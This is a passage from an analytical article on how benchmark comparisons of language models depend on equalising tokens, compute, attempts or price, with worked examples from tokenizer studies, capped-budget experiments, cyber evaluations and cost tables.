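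Training can also reduce the number of tokens a model uses. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.6 for both task success and efficiency, so that the model takes a more direct path through a task. If GPT-5.6 uses fewer tokens than a rival under the same limit, some of that difference comes from this training. A tester who forced both models to use the same number of tokens would give OpenAI no credit for that efficiency.

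Deciding where to spend tokens is also a skill, and current models may have little of it. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) describes exam-style tests in which a model had one token budget for a set of questions that varied in difficulty and point value. The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given, spent heavily on the early ones and gave little weight to how many points each was worth. When prompted to plan, they spread their tokens more evenly but still didn't favor the questions worth more points. A test with a separate budget for each question would miss this weakness, because the tester has already divided the tokens.

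The same reasoning applies to a router, a program that chooses which model handles each request or how much compute the request gets. According to Web Directions' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, a summary of an interview with Brown from June 2026, Brown thinks testers should evaluate routers under the same budget constraints as single models. The router can still divide its total budget among tasks, but it can't score higher just because that total is larger.

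Effort settings fall somewhere between a limit imposed from outside and a habit the model learned in training. If two models differ only because their vendors chose different defaults, a user can remove the difference by changing one line in a request. A tendency to use more or less compute at every setting is harder to remove and is more clearly a property of the model.

Holding spending equal is also difficult in practice, because the first formula uses B's score at 100 million tokens and B stops after 1 million. To get it to continue, a tester could raise its effort setting, ask it to check its answer, or run it a hundred times and choose among the results. Each method may give a different score, so even *s_B*(*x_A*) depends on the method chosen. McFadyen and colleagues used a prompt that invited the model either to refine its last answer or to try a substantially different approach, so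 their curves show what models achieve with encouragement that an ordinary user may never give.

Giving every model the same token limit doesn't force any of them to continue, but a tight limit penalises models that write at length. In tests by Guedes de Souza and Panisson, Qwen-3 32B, which writes long reasoning before it answers, was still unfinished on 59.7% of the GPQA Diamond science questions at the largest budget, 4,096 tokens, compared with 0.5% for LLaMA-3.3 70B. On a set of competition mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20b scored highest, with 71.0%, when unfinished answers counted as wrong, but Qwen-3 scored highest, with 86.7%, on the problems that all four models finished.

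The paper calls both measures legitimate, one for the ability to answer within the budget and the other for the ability to answer given enough tokens. The second is harder to interpret because the problems that every model finishes in 4,096 tokens are probably the easier ones, so Qwen-3's lead on them may not extend to the problems it never finished.

Whether to equalise spending depends on what someone wants to know.

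| Question | Treatment of spending | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does a new training method make better use of compute? | Hold it equal | A method that only lengthens answers would otherwise look like an improvement |
| What will happen if a team switches models and leaves every setting alone? | Leave each model at its default | The new model's habits come with it |
| Which model can do more with $50,000 a year? | Hold total dollars equal and let each model divide them among tasks | The buyer benefits from good allocation and pays for bad |
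| Which model would help a well-funded attacker more? | Hold it equal, at what the attacker could afford | An attacker can override defaults and raise limits |
| Which model is better at judging when its work is finished? | Give both the same high limit and record what they use | Fixing the amount would erase the behaviour under study |

### Brown's example of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4

Brown argued in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* (June 2026) that single-number benchmarks obscure both what models can do and trends that matter for safety. Brown's example was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its predecessor, GPT-5.4.

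OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives one score per model for each benchmark. On OpenAI's internal hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 88.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 83.7%. On CyberGym, another cybersecurity benchmark, they scored 81.8% and 79.0%. These leads of 4.4 and 2.8 points suggest a modest improvement. Brown contrasts such single scores with a chart that plots score against inference compute.

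But the two charts come from different cybersecurity tests. The models might look further apart on one chart because its tasks are harder, its scaffold is better or its scores are further from 100%, rather than because it shows a whole curve. Brown's example illustrates how a single score can mislead, but it doesn't isolate the effect of compute. To do that, someone would have to run both models on the same test at several budgets.

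The launch results aren't enough to calculate how much of the 4.4-point lead came from differences in inference compute. OpenAI ran its GPT models at extra-high effort, but an effort label doesn't fix the amount of compute, and the table of scores has no token counts.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5.4 on three coding benchmarks while using fewer tokens. It led by 7.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, 4.6 on an internal test called Expert-SWE and 0.9 on SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.5 would lead by at least this much if both models used the same number of tokens, as long as extra tokens don't lower either model's score. The same minimum isn't guaranteed at equal compute, because GPT-5.5 costs more per token than GPT-5.4 and may also perform more operations per token.

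The safety report that OpenAI published with GPT-5.5 provides better evidence on cybersecurity, as it includes outside testers' results for both models on the same tasks. One of the testers, Irregular, ran CyScenarioBench, a set of 11 long hacking scenarios. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 26% of its attempts and GPT-5.4 in 9%, and GPT-5.5's cost per success was lower by a factor of 2.7.

These figures allow a rough check on spending. The average cost of an attempt equals the success rate multiplied by the cost per success. For GPT-5.5 relative to GPT-5.4, that gives

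(26 / 9) × (1 / 2.7) ≈ 1.07

An average attempt by GPT-5.5 thus cost about 7% more, while its success rate was nearly three times as high. If this estimate is right, most of the 17-point gap reflects a difference in ability at equal spending. The estimate depends on how Irregular averaged the costs, because a scenario that a model never solves has no cost per success. With only 11 scenarios, one or two could also account for much of the gap.

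AISI tested both models on expert-level cyber tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in one attempt and in at least one of five attempts, with AISI's margins of error.

| Model | One attempt | Any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% ± 19.2 | 71.4% ± 19.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.7% ± 15.9 | 90.5% ± 12.9 |
| Lead of GPT-5.5 | 14.3 points | 19.1 points |

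GPT-5.5's lead grew by about five points when each model had five attempts, which is one way to raise the budget. This fits Brown's argument, but the change is far smaller than the margins of error. AISI also observed that performance was still rising at the 50-million-token limit, so these leads may not hold at larger budgets.

McFadyen and colleagues provide stronger evidence for the general claim, although they did not test GPT-5.5. They used the same scaffold and tasks for each generation and found that newer models began to succeed at smaller budgets than older ones. After that point, the newer models' scores also rose faster as the budget grew, except on HealthBench. On benchmarks with this pattern, a test with a small budget tends to understate a new model's lead.

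### Running every model to its plateau

One reply is that testers should give every model as much compute as it can use, so that differences in compute no longer matter. This works if both curves are flat above some budget. The ability part of the gap is then the same at every budget above that level, and the two formulas agree.

Many models never reach that region in a test. None did in AISI's hacking exercises, and on The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Longer runs would help, but they take time as well as money. Brown notes that the only way to know for certain what a model will do after a month of work is to run it for a month.

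Where a model plateaus also depends on the test protocol. On HLE, Claude Opus 4 levelled off before 5 million tokens when McFadyen and colleagues gave it no feedback. When they told it whether each answer was correct, it was still improving at 5 million tokens. A tester who ran models to their plateau on HLE would have to decide whether to give feedback, and a better scaffold might move the plateau again.

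Training may also affect where a model plateaus. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes models that improve with extra compute only up to the largest amount they used per task in training from models that keep improving beyond it. For the first kind, a plateau may partly reflect how long the developer let the model work during training. For the second kind, a tester may find no plateau at any affordable budget. Tillman expects developers to get better at producing the second kind, which would make the plateau rule harder to apply over time.

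Some accuracy curves have a peak instead of a plateau. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports tests of two open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, on 60 AIME problems at budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy was highest at about 12,000 tokens and then fell. For such models, "as much as it can use" would have to mean the budget at which each model scores best.

Choosing the budget where a model scores highest will usually overstate its accuracy a little, because the scores are noisy. The experiment had 32 budgets and 60 problems, so a single problem changes a score by 1.7 points. A model tested at more budgets also has more chances of a lucky score. Testers can avoid this by choosing each model's budget on one set of problems and measuring its score on another. The bounds on a published gap assume that extra compute does no harm, so they don't hold when accuracy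 falls as compute increases.

Ranking models by their plateaus suits claims about the most a model can do under a given protocol, such as whether it could carry out a dangerous attack at all. Even when the plateaus are well measured, the ranking doesn't show which model is better with less compute. Suppose A's score stayed at 60% above 100 million tokens per task and B's at 59%, but B scored higher at 10 million. A would rank first, yet B would be the better choice for anyone limited to 10 million tokens.

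### Comparing products as shipped

Another reply is that buyers don't care about equal compute. They pay for a product with certain settings, and a model's better results still count if they come from longer reasoning. This is a good reason not to treat every difference in compute as an error. A company that plans to use a model at its default setting learns more from a test at that setting than from one that forces two models to write equally long answers.

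But buyers care what the result costs. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, argues that the cost per task matters, not the cost per token. Its example is Anthropic's Mythos, which may cost five times as much per token as Opus but can solve the same problem with fewer tokens. A ranking by score alone omits the cost per task, so it doesn't describe the product a buyer would be choosing.

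Many published scores come from configurations that differ from the shipped product. OpenAI ran all its GPT-5.5 tests at extra-high effort in a research environment, and notes that the output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's. A customer who chose a GPT-5.6 model for its score at extra-high effort but kept the default medium effort would be using a configuration that the score didn't cover.

The default budget is also a business decision, which a vendor can change without changing the model's weights. If the vendor of B raised its default from 1 million to 100 million tokens, B's leaderboard score would rise from 45% to 59%. That rise belongs in a ranking of shipped products, but a reader who took the scores as measures of ability would think that B had become a better model.

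Buyers can also change the settings. Suppose both vendors charge $1 per million tokens and a company has 100 tasks. The company can choose any of the six configurations in the example, including four that the leaderboard doesn't list.

| Configuration | Total cost | Tasks solved | Net value at $200 per solved task | Net value at $5,000 per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 1 million tokens | $100 | 40 | $7,900 | $199,900 |
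| A, 10 million tokens | $1,000 | 50 | $9,000 | $249,000 |
| A, 100 million tokens (listed) | $10,000 | 60 | $2,000 | $290,000 |
| B, 1 million tokens (listed) | $100 | 45 | $8,900 | $224,900 |
| B, 10 million tokens | $1,000 | 52 | $9,400 | $259,000 |
| B, 100 million tokens | $10,000 | 59 | $1,800 | $285,000 |

If each solved task is worth $200, the best choice is B with 10 million tokens, which the leaderboard doesn't show. If each is worth $5,000, the best choice is A with 100 million tokens, the leaderboard's top entry. Even then, A's 15-point lead overstates what the company gains by choosing it over B, because B would solve only one task fewer with the same $10,000.

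## Ranking models at equal tokens or equal attempts

The last example assumed that a token meant the same for the invented models A and B. Real models differ in how they split text into tokens and in how much computation they do per token. If a tester allows two models 10,000 tokens each, one may still do almost 20 times as much computation as the other. If the tester instead allows each model one attempt, their token counts can differ too.

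### What equal tokens leave unequal

In the rule of thumb, operations ≈ 2 × *N* × (*R* + *W*), an equal token count fixes at most *R* + *W*, the number of tokens read and written.

The amount of text that part holds depends on the tokenizer. Suppose two models each have 10 billion active parameters, but one averages four characters per token and the other three. If each writes 12,000 tokens, each performs 2.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, but the first writes 48,000 characters and the second 36,000. If each writes 36,000 characters, the first needs 9,000 tokens and the second 12,000, so the second does a third more arithmetic. A tester therefore can't equalise both the tokens and the text. Because the prompt is a fixed text, a budget that includes input leaves less room for reasoning when the tokenizer splits text into more tokens.

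Arithmetic per token can differ far more than that. LLaMA-3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, uses all of its 70 billion parameters for every token. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss-20b lists 20.9 billion parameters, of which 3.6 billion are active per token. The two models therefore perform about 140 billion and 7.2 billion operations per token, a ratio of 19. Using their total parameter counts instead would give a ratio of only 3.3. For closed models, the active parameter count is an estimate.

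The tester also has to decide which tokens to count. The figures below are from one run of each of two invented models. Cached input is text from earlier turns whose intermediate results the provider has stored, so processing it again takes much less computation than the first time.

| Tokens in one run | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Cached input | 300,000 | 40,000 |
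| Hidden reasoning | 9,000 | 3,000 |
| Visible output | 1,000 | 5,000 |

Two testers could both report that they held tokens equal and mean quite different things, because they may count different kinds of tokens. D uses five times as many visible output tokens as C. When hidden reasoning is included, C uses more, with 10,000 tokens to D's 8,000. When new input is added, D uses more, with 68,000 to C's 30,000. When cached input is also added, C uses more again, with 330,000 to D's 108,000.

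### Measured differences between tokenizers

No single factor converts one model's tokens into another's, because the number of characters per token depends on both the tokenizer and the text. In *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) ran ten tokenizers over eight kinds of text. Between the most and least compact tokenizers, the number of characters per token differed by 100% on digits and emojis and by roughly 20 to 50% on the other six kinds, which included essays, scientific papers and Python code. Within each tokenizer, a token covered about 25% more characters in an essay than in technical writing. The popular rule that a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, does not account for these differences.

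A tokenizer can also change between versions of the same product. Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.7 has a new one, which turns the same input into roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as Opus 4.6 does, depending on the content. Some outside measurements were higher. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) used a tool that counts the tokens in the same text under several Claude models. For the Opus 4.7 system prompt (its standing instructions), the new tokenizer produced 1.46 times as many tokens as the old one.

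In *Stop comparing price per million tokens*, Bianconi sent identical inputs to three vendors' official token counters. His company, TensorZero, offers software that tracks token use. The table gives each count as a multiple of the count for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the last column is calculated from the two before it. YAML and JSON are formats for structured data.

| Input | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 relative to 4.6 |
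|---|---|---|---|---|
| The *Iliad* | 1.06 | 1.17 | 1.57 | 1.34 |
| YAML | 1.18 | 1.25 | 1.53 | 1.22 |
| JSON | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.70 | 1.39 |
| Tool definitions | 1.82 | 2.06 | 2.65 | 1.29 |

The token counts for the tool definitions probably overstate the effect of the tokenizer, because a service may add its own instructions to the definitions before counting. The *Iliad* is a cleaner test, and Opus 4.7 needs 57% more tokens than GPT-5.4 to encode it.

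The effect of the new tokenizer also depends on the language. The Japanese technology site @IT found that Japanese text took about 1.95 times as many tokens as the equivalent English in earlier Claude models and 1.39 times as many in Opus 4.7. The Japanese count had barely changed, so the English count must have risen by about 40%. If a test gave Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 the same token cap, the newer model would have room for less English text but about as much Japanese.

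Setting the cap in characters or bytes would equalise the length of the text but not the computation. Dividing a score by bytes also doesn't always remove the tokenizer's effect. *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) showed that untrained models with different tokenizers get different per-byte scores for predicting text.

### Token counts at equal accuracy

Models differ much more in how much text they write than in how they split it into tokens. In *OckBench*, Du, Kang and colleagues (2025) ran 37 combinations of model and effort setting on 200 questions in mathematics, coding and science. They counted all output tokens, including reasoning, but not input tokens.

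| Configuration | Correct | Average output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | 82.0% | 3,177 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 86.0% | 4,692 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0% | 7,481 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.5% | 28,582 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, maximum effort | 80.0% | 72,626 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, maximum effort | 82.5% | 83,585 |

With 200 questions, each accuracy has a margin of error of about five points, so these configurations are close to tied, but their token counts differ widely. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote 26.3 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4. Opus 4.6 wrote 3.8 times as many as Opus 4.7, and the gap in text is probably larger because Opus 4.7's tokens tend to be shorter. If Opus 4.7's tokenizer uses 1.3 times as many tokens as Opus 4.6's for this kind of writing, Opus 4.6 wrote about five times as much text.

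To check whether tokenizers could explain such gaps, Du, Kang and colleagues ran several over one model's complete output. The counts differed by at most 10%. That isn't a safe allowance for other tests, because Roberts and colleagues and Bianconi measured much larger differences, and the sample covers only one model's answers to one set of questions. But even a tokenizer difference of 57% would leave a gap of about 17 between DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4.

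There are better reasons to doubt the exact size of the gap. The team chose questions on which token use varied most between models, so the gaps are larger than they would be on a random sample. GPT-5.4's token counts also look odd, because its average on the mathematics questions falls from 4,646 at low effort to 3,235 at medium and 659 at high, while GPT-5.5's rises with effort, as expected. Some of GPT-5.4's hidden reasoning may be missing from the counts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's ratio against GPT-5.5 at medium effort is 17.8.

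Ranking models by tokens can also give a different order from ranking them by computation. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 billion active parameters for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 49 billion for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Pro wrote 13% fewer tokens than Flash but, by the rule of thumb, did about 3.3 times as much arithmetic to write them.

*OckBench* combines accuracy and length in a single score:

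score = accuracy − 10 × ln(*T* / 10,000 + 1)

Here *T* is the average number of output tokens, and for long answers each doubling of *T* lowers the score by almost seven points. The formula penalizes Flash and Pro equally for each token, although a Pro token takes nearly four times as much arithmetic. Du, Kang and colleagues chose the factor of 10 partly because it ranks newer and larger models above older and smaller ones in the same family, as they expected. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that larger models reason more efficiently, and the raw token counts are better evidence.

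### Four models under seven caps

Guedes de Souza and Panisson ran the most complete test of how a shared token cap affects model rankings. They tested LLaMA-3 8B, LLaMA-3.3 70B, Qwen-3 32B and gpt-oss-20b on 1,319 grade-school math word problems (GSM8K), 500 competition math problems (MATH-500) and 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). Each model attempted every question once under each of seven caps, from 64 to 4,096 tokens, for a total of 56,476 runs. Unfinished answers counted as wrong.

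They compared the top two models at each cap with McNemar's test, which counts only the questions that exactly one of the two answered correctly. If the models were equally good, those questions should split about evenly between them. The *p*-value is the probability that equally good models would produce a split at least as lopsided as the one observed.

| Benchmark | Cap | Leader | Runner-up | *p* |
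|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 256 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 62% | gpt-oss-20b, 49% | < 0.001 |
| | 512 | gpt-oss-20b, 79% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 77% | 0.10 |
| | 1,024 | gpt-oss-20b, 92% | Qwen-3 32B, 80% | < 0.001 |
| | 4,096 | gpt-oss-20b, 95% | Qwen-3 32B, 92% | < 0.001 |
| MATH-500 | 256 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 21% | LLaMA-3 8B, 14% | < 0.001 |
| | 512 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 49% | gpt-oss-20b, 30% | < 0.001 |
| | 1,024 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 63% | gpt-oss-20b, 48% | < 0.001 |
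| | 4,096 | gpt-oss-20b, 71% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 67% | 0.11 |
| GPQA Diamond | 256 | LLaMA-3 8B, 7% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 5% | 0.30 |
| | 512 | LLaMA-3 8B, 21% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 14% | 0.03 |
| | 1,024 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 41% | gpt-oss-20b, 28% | < 0.01 |
| | 4,096 | gpt-oss-20b, 51% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 50% | 0.89 |

The paper's abstract reports reversals on all three benchmarks with *p* < 0.01. For changes in first place, this is true only on GSM8K, where LLaMA-3.3 70B leads clearly at 256 tokens and gpt-oss-20b leads clearly from 1,024. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b closes a 15-point gap, but its final lead could easily be chance. On GPQA Diamond, LLaMA-3 8B's lead at 512 tokens is significant at the 5% level, but its score of 21% is below the 25% expected from guessing at random among four options. It came first because it finished more of its answers within the token limit, so its lead is little evidence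 of how much science it knows.

LLaMA-3.3 70B loses its leads over gpt-oss-20b when the two are compared at equal arithmetic instead of equal tokens. If gpt-oss-20b fills its cap of 4,096 tokens, it performs about 2.9 × 10¹³ operations to write them. LLaMA-3.3 70B passes that figure before it has written 256 tokens. At equal arithmetic, it would therefore score at most 62% on GSM8K (against gpt-oss-20b's 95%), 21% on MATH-500 (against 71%) and 5% on GPQA Diamond (against 51%). LLaMA-3.3 70B improves with more tokens, but it doesn't beat gpt-oss-20b's 4,096-token scores at any of the listed caps.

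#### Answers lost at higher caps

As the cap rose, the model's answer changed from right to wrong at least once on 3.6% to 25.8% of questions, depending on the model and benchmark. Guedes de Souza and Panisson interpret this as overthinking, in which further reasoning leads a model to abandon a correct answer. To rule out truncation as the cause, they repeated the count using only finished answers. The rate fell from 25.8% to 19.1% for LLaMA-3 8B on GPQA Diamond, and from 11.7% to 3.3% for Qwen-3 32B on GSM8K. They also found 1,193 pairs of finished runs in which a model was right under a lower cap and wrong under a higher one, though a question can appear in several pairs.

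This reading is doubtful because the cap was only a cutoff. The prompts didn't mention it, and the models always chose their most probable next token, which should give the same text every time. A model that finishes its answer in 400 tokens should therefore write the same answer whether the cap is 512 or 4,096. When the answer changed, something other than the cap must have changed it, most likely small numerical differences between runs on the providers' servers. LLaMA-3 8B, which ran on three providers, accounts for 712 of the 1,193 pairs, but switching providers can't be the whole cause, since LLaMA-3.3 70B ran on only one and still had 297 pairs. The lost answers are better evidence of noise between runs than of harm from extra tokens. The low overlap between models also fits this explanation, since at most 14% of the affected questions were affected in two or more models.

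#### How truncation sets the ranking

Under a hard cap with unfinished answers marked wrong,

score = share of answers finished × accuracy on finished answers

Qwen-3 32B left 59.7% of the GPQA Diamond questions unfinished at 4,096 tokens, so it could have scored at most 40.3%. Both gpt-oss-20b and LLaMA-3.3 70B scored about 50%, so Qwen-3 32B would have ranked below them even if every answer it finished had been correct.

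In the study's check of questions that all four models finished, Qwen-3 32B led on MATH-500, but gpt-oss-20b still led on GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. At 4,096 tokens, gpt-oss-20b scored 95.9% to Qwen-3 32B's 93.2% on 1,264 GSM8K questions, and 85.9% to 64.8% on 71 GPQA Diamond questions. Both differences are significant, so truncation doesn't explain all of gpt-oss-20b's advantage.

The 71 questions seem to be the easier ones, though. The model gpt-oss-20b answered about 61 of them correctly, but only about 40 of the other 127, or 31%. Qwen-3 32B might do relatively better or worse on those 127 if it had room to finish.

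### A small model that beat Gemini under a cap

Zeng and colleagues trained models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to reason more briefly. Their method, TokenProbe, uses the probability the model assigned to each token it wrote. It treats stretches where these probabilities are unusually high as the core of the reasoning, and training discourages the rest once an answer runs too long. According to the abstract, the method can outperform Gemini-3.1-Pro, a far larger Google model, "under matched reasoning-length budgets". The table shows results on 1,288 competition problems, with two versions of the training method.

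| Model | Limit per answer | Average tokens | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained for brevity (version 1) | 8,192, hard cap | 1,476 | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for brevity (version 2) | 8,192, hard cap | 2,313 | 68.3% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2,048, requested in the prompt | 1,586 | 54.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 8,192 | 2,581 | 88.0% |

The claim rests on the first and third rows, where the small model leads by 8.3 points and the average lengths are nearly equal. But the small model could use few tokens on easy problems and up to 8,192 on a hard one, while Gemini was instructed to stay within 2,048 on every problem. Zeng and colleagues call this a soft instruction, but a hard cutoff seems to have been in force as well, because two other large models in the same comparison averaged exactly 2,048 tokens on the AIME problems and solved none of them.

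The fourth row comes from an extra run that Zeng and colleagues report in an appendix. With the same nominal budget as the small models, Gemini leads the two trained versions by 25 and 20 points. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 79.2% to 99.4%, while its average response length there grew by only 111 tokens. We would expect such a large gain from so few extra tokens if many of the earlier answers had been cut off when they were almost finished. Zeng and colleagues concede that Gemini can substantially outperform the small models at this budget, but argue that the small models are much cheaper to run.

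The cap also exaggerates the training method's gain over the original model. Under the 8,192-token cap, untrained Qwen3-8B scored 61.9%, so version 2 appears to add 6.4 points. Elsewhere in the paper, untrained Qwen3-8B scores 72.5% with an average of 9,244 tokens, so the cap there must have been higher. Much of the apparent gain seems to come from finishing within the cap.

TokenProbe makes models more concise, which is useful in itself. When Zeng and colleagues cut off Qwen3-4B without TokenProbe training at 2,048 tokens, it failed to finish 93.3% of its answers and its score fell from 62.4% to 31.9%. The trained versions scored 61.0% and 62.3% while averaging about 2,000 tokens, although they were free to write more on hard problems.

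Another of the paper's experiments shows that a token cap can thoroughly rearrange a ranking. Zeng and colleagues let six other models write up to 256,000 tokens per answer, which in practice was no limit. They then marked every answer longer than a chosen cap as wrong, without rerunning the models.

| Model | Average tokens without a cap | Correct without a cap | Correct at 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
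| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 18,099 | 92.2% | 7.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 4,844 | 91.4% | 31.1% |
| Hunyuan3 | 12,384 | 89.6% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-Next | 8,619 | 89.4% | 27.7% |
| GLM-Air | 12,125 | 89.0% | 10.6% |
| Step-Flash | 13,907 | 87.3% | 40.9% |

A cap of 2,048 tokens moves the best model to last place and the worst to first. Average length doesn't fully predict the result. Step-Flash, for example, writes a lot on average but little on easy problems, so it solves many of those before the cap. The models weren't told about any cap, and some might have answered more briefly if they had been. The last column therefore measures how often a model's normal answer is correct and fits within 2,048 tokens. This is useful to know for an application with that cutoff, but it is a poor measure of which model is better at mathematics.

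### Equal attempts

Many benchmarks allow each model the same number of attempts, most often one. With several attempts, testers often report pass@*k*, the share of tasks with at least one correct answer in *k* attempts. When attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose model A solves 30% of tasks per attempt and uses 20,000 tokens each time, while model B solves 20% and uses 5,000. A scores 10 points higher on one attempt and also leads at every other equal number of attempts. But B can make four attempts with 20,000 tokens, and the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%.

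| Basis of comparison | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt each | 30% | 20% |
| Four attempts each | 76% | 59% |
| 20,000 tokens each | 30% (one attempt) | 59% (four attempts) |
| 80,000 tokens each | 76% (four attempts) | 97% (sixteen attempts) |

B's advantage at equal tokens depends on how short its attempts are. The two models' failure rates per token are equal when B's attempts are 20,000 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.7, or about 12,500, tokens long. If B's attempts were longer than that, A would also win over a large shared token budget.

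#### Choosing the right answer

B scores 59% only if something can pick out its correct answer. If B submits one of its four answers at random, it still scores 20%. A vote helps if the wrong answers are scattered and the right one recurs, but if B usually makes the same mistake, the vote will select that mistake.

Suppose a checker examines B's answers in order and submits the first one it accepts. It always accepts a correct answer, but it also accepts a wrong one with probability *f*. Each attempt is wrong and rejected with probability *r* = 0.8 × (1 − *f*), so the chance of submitting a correct answer within four attempts is 0.2 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³).

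| Wrong answers the checker accepts | B's score with four attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| 10% | 52% |
| 50% | 32% |
| All | 20% |

If the checker accepts half of the wrong answers, B scores barely higher than A. Checking may also use tokens. If a perfect checker needs 2,000 tokens per answer, B can make only two attempts within 20,000 tokens, and its score drops to 36%.

Guedes de Souza and Panisson found a wide gap between having a right answer among several models' answers and choosing it. On GPQA Diamond with a 4,096-token cap, at least one of their four models was right on about 79% of questions, 28 points more than the best single model. Part of that is luck, since four random guessers would include the right option on 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%, of four-option questions. They also trained a program to choose a model for each question. Averaged over all seven token caps on GPQA Diamond,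 it scored 22.9%, compared with 23.4% for using gpt-oss-20b every time and 39.2% for perfect choices.

#### Why the formula is usually too optimistic

An average success rate of 20% can describe very different models. If B has a 20% chance on every task, four attempts give 59%. If it has a 40% chance on half the tasks and none on the rest, four attempts give 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁴), or 44%. If it always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the others, four attempts still give 20%. The correct calculation applies the formula to each task separately and then averages:

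pass@*k* = average over tasks *i* of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)^*k*

Applying the simple formula to the average success rate gives the highest multi-attempt score possible for that average. In AISI's cyber tests, GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% with one attempt and 71.4% with five, while the formula gives 97.6% for five. Two models with the same single-attempt score can also score differently when given more attempts, so a tester who wants to compare models over many attempts has to run them many times on each task.

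Comparing models at equal attempts is reasonable when attempts are scarce. If a person has to review every proposed repair, or a website locks after three failed logins, a model gains little from using less compute per attempt. But equal attempts are a poor measure of equal compute, because attempts can vary widely in how much they use. Equal total tokens are a closer measure, though the total can still be divided in different ways, and AISI's results changed when it split one long run into ten short ones.

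### When equal tokens are a fair basis

Equal tokens come closest to equal compute when the models share a tokenizer and an architecture, as Qwen3-8B does before and after TokenProbe training. Training changed the values of the weights but not their number, so a thousand tokens at the same point in a context take the same arithmetic in both versions. The tester still has to count the same kinds of token for both and set a cap high enough that truncation doesn't decide the result. Models of different sizes in one family may share a tokenizer, but their architectures differ, as those of DeepSeek's Flash and Pro do.

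Tokens are also the right unit for questions about context length itself, because a model's context window is a limit in tokens. For example, someone may want to know how well two models work when each is limited to 32,000 tokens of context. It doesn't matter for this comparison if one model does more arithmetic to fill that space. If the question is instead how long a document each model can handle, the tester should convert tokens to characters. Roberts and colleagues did this for advertised context limits and found that equal token limits can hold different amounts of text.

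For other pairs, a result at equal tokens can still show which model would win at equal arithmetic, if the winner does less arithmetic per token. On GSM8K at 4,096 tokens, gpt-oss-20b beat Qwen-3 32B, which does about nine times as much arithmetic per token. At equal arithmetic, gpt-oss-20b would get more tokens than Qwen, so its lead should survive as long as extra tokens don't lower either model's score. This reasoning doesn't apply to LLaMA-3.3 70B's lead at 256 tokens, because LLaMA does more arithmetic per token than the model it beat.

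## Ranking models at equal price or equal time

A dollar or a second is the same unit for every model, unlike a token. Vendors also tend to charge more per token for models that need more computation, so comparing models at equal price partly accounts for this difference, while comparing them at equal token counts does not. But vendors set prices and speeds for commercial reasons, and can change both while the model stays the same. Comparisons at equal price or equal time are therefore better for deciding which model to use than for finding out which one uses compute more efficiently.

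### The bill for a task

Suppose a model reads *R* new tokens and *K* cached tokens during a task and writes *W* tokens, including hidden reasoning. The customer pays

bill = *a* × *R* + *c* × *K* + *b* × *W* + tool charges

Here *a*, *c* and *b* are the vendor's posted rates for new input, cached input and output. Tool charges cover extras such as paid web searches. Some vendors also charge for putting text into the cache. OpenAI introduced this charge with GPT-5.6, at 1.25 times the input rate, and kept its 90% discount for reading cached text. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, explains that stored text takes up memory whether or not anyone uses it again.

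The table below shows how the parts add up for a call-centre consultancy. According to its records, its coding agents, which run on Claude, used these tokens on one server over 27 days in September 2026. The prices are based on the rates that Tom's Hardware gives in *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* and exclude any charge for storing text.

| | Tokens | Claude Opus 5.5, rate per million | Opus 5.5, cost | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak rate per million | DeepSeek, cost |
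|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 14.3 billion | $4.00 | $57,200 | $0.15 | $2,145 |
| Cached input | 374.2 billion | $0.20 | $74,840 | $0.003 | $1,123 |
| Output | 393 million | $20.00 | $7,860 | $0.60 | $236 |
| Total | | | about $140,000 | | about $3,500 |

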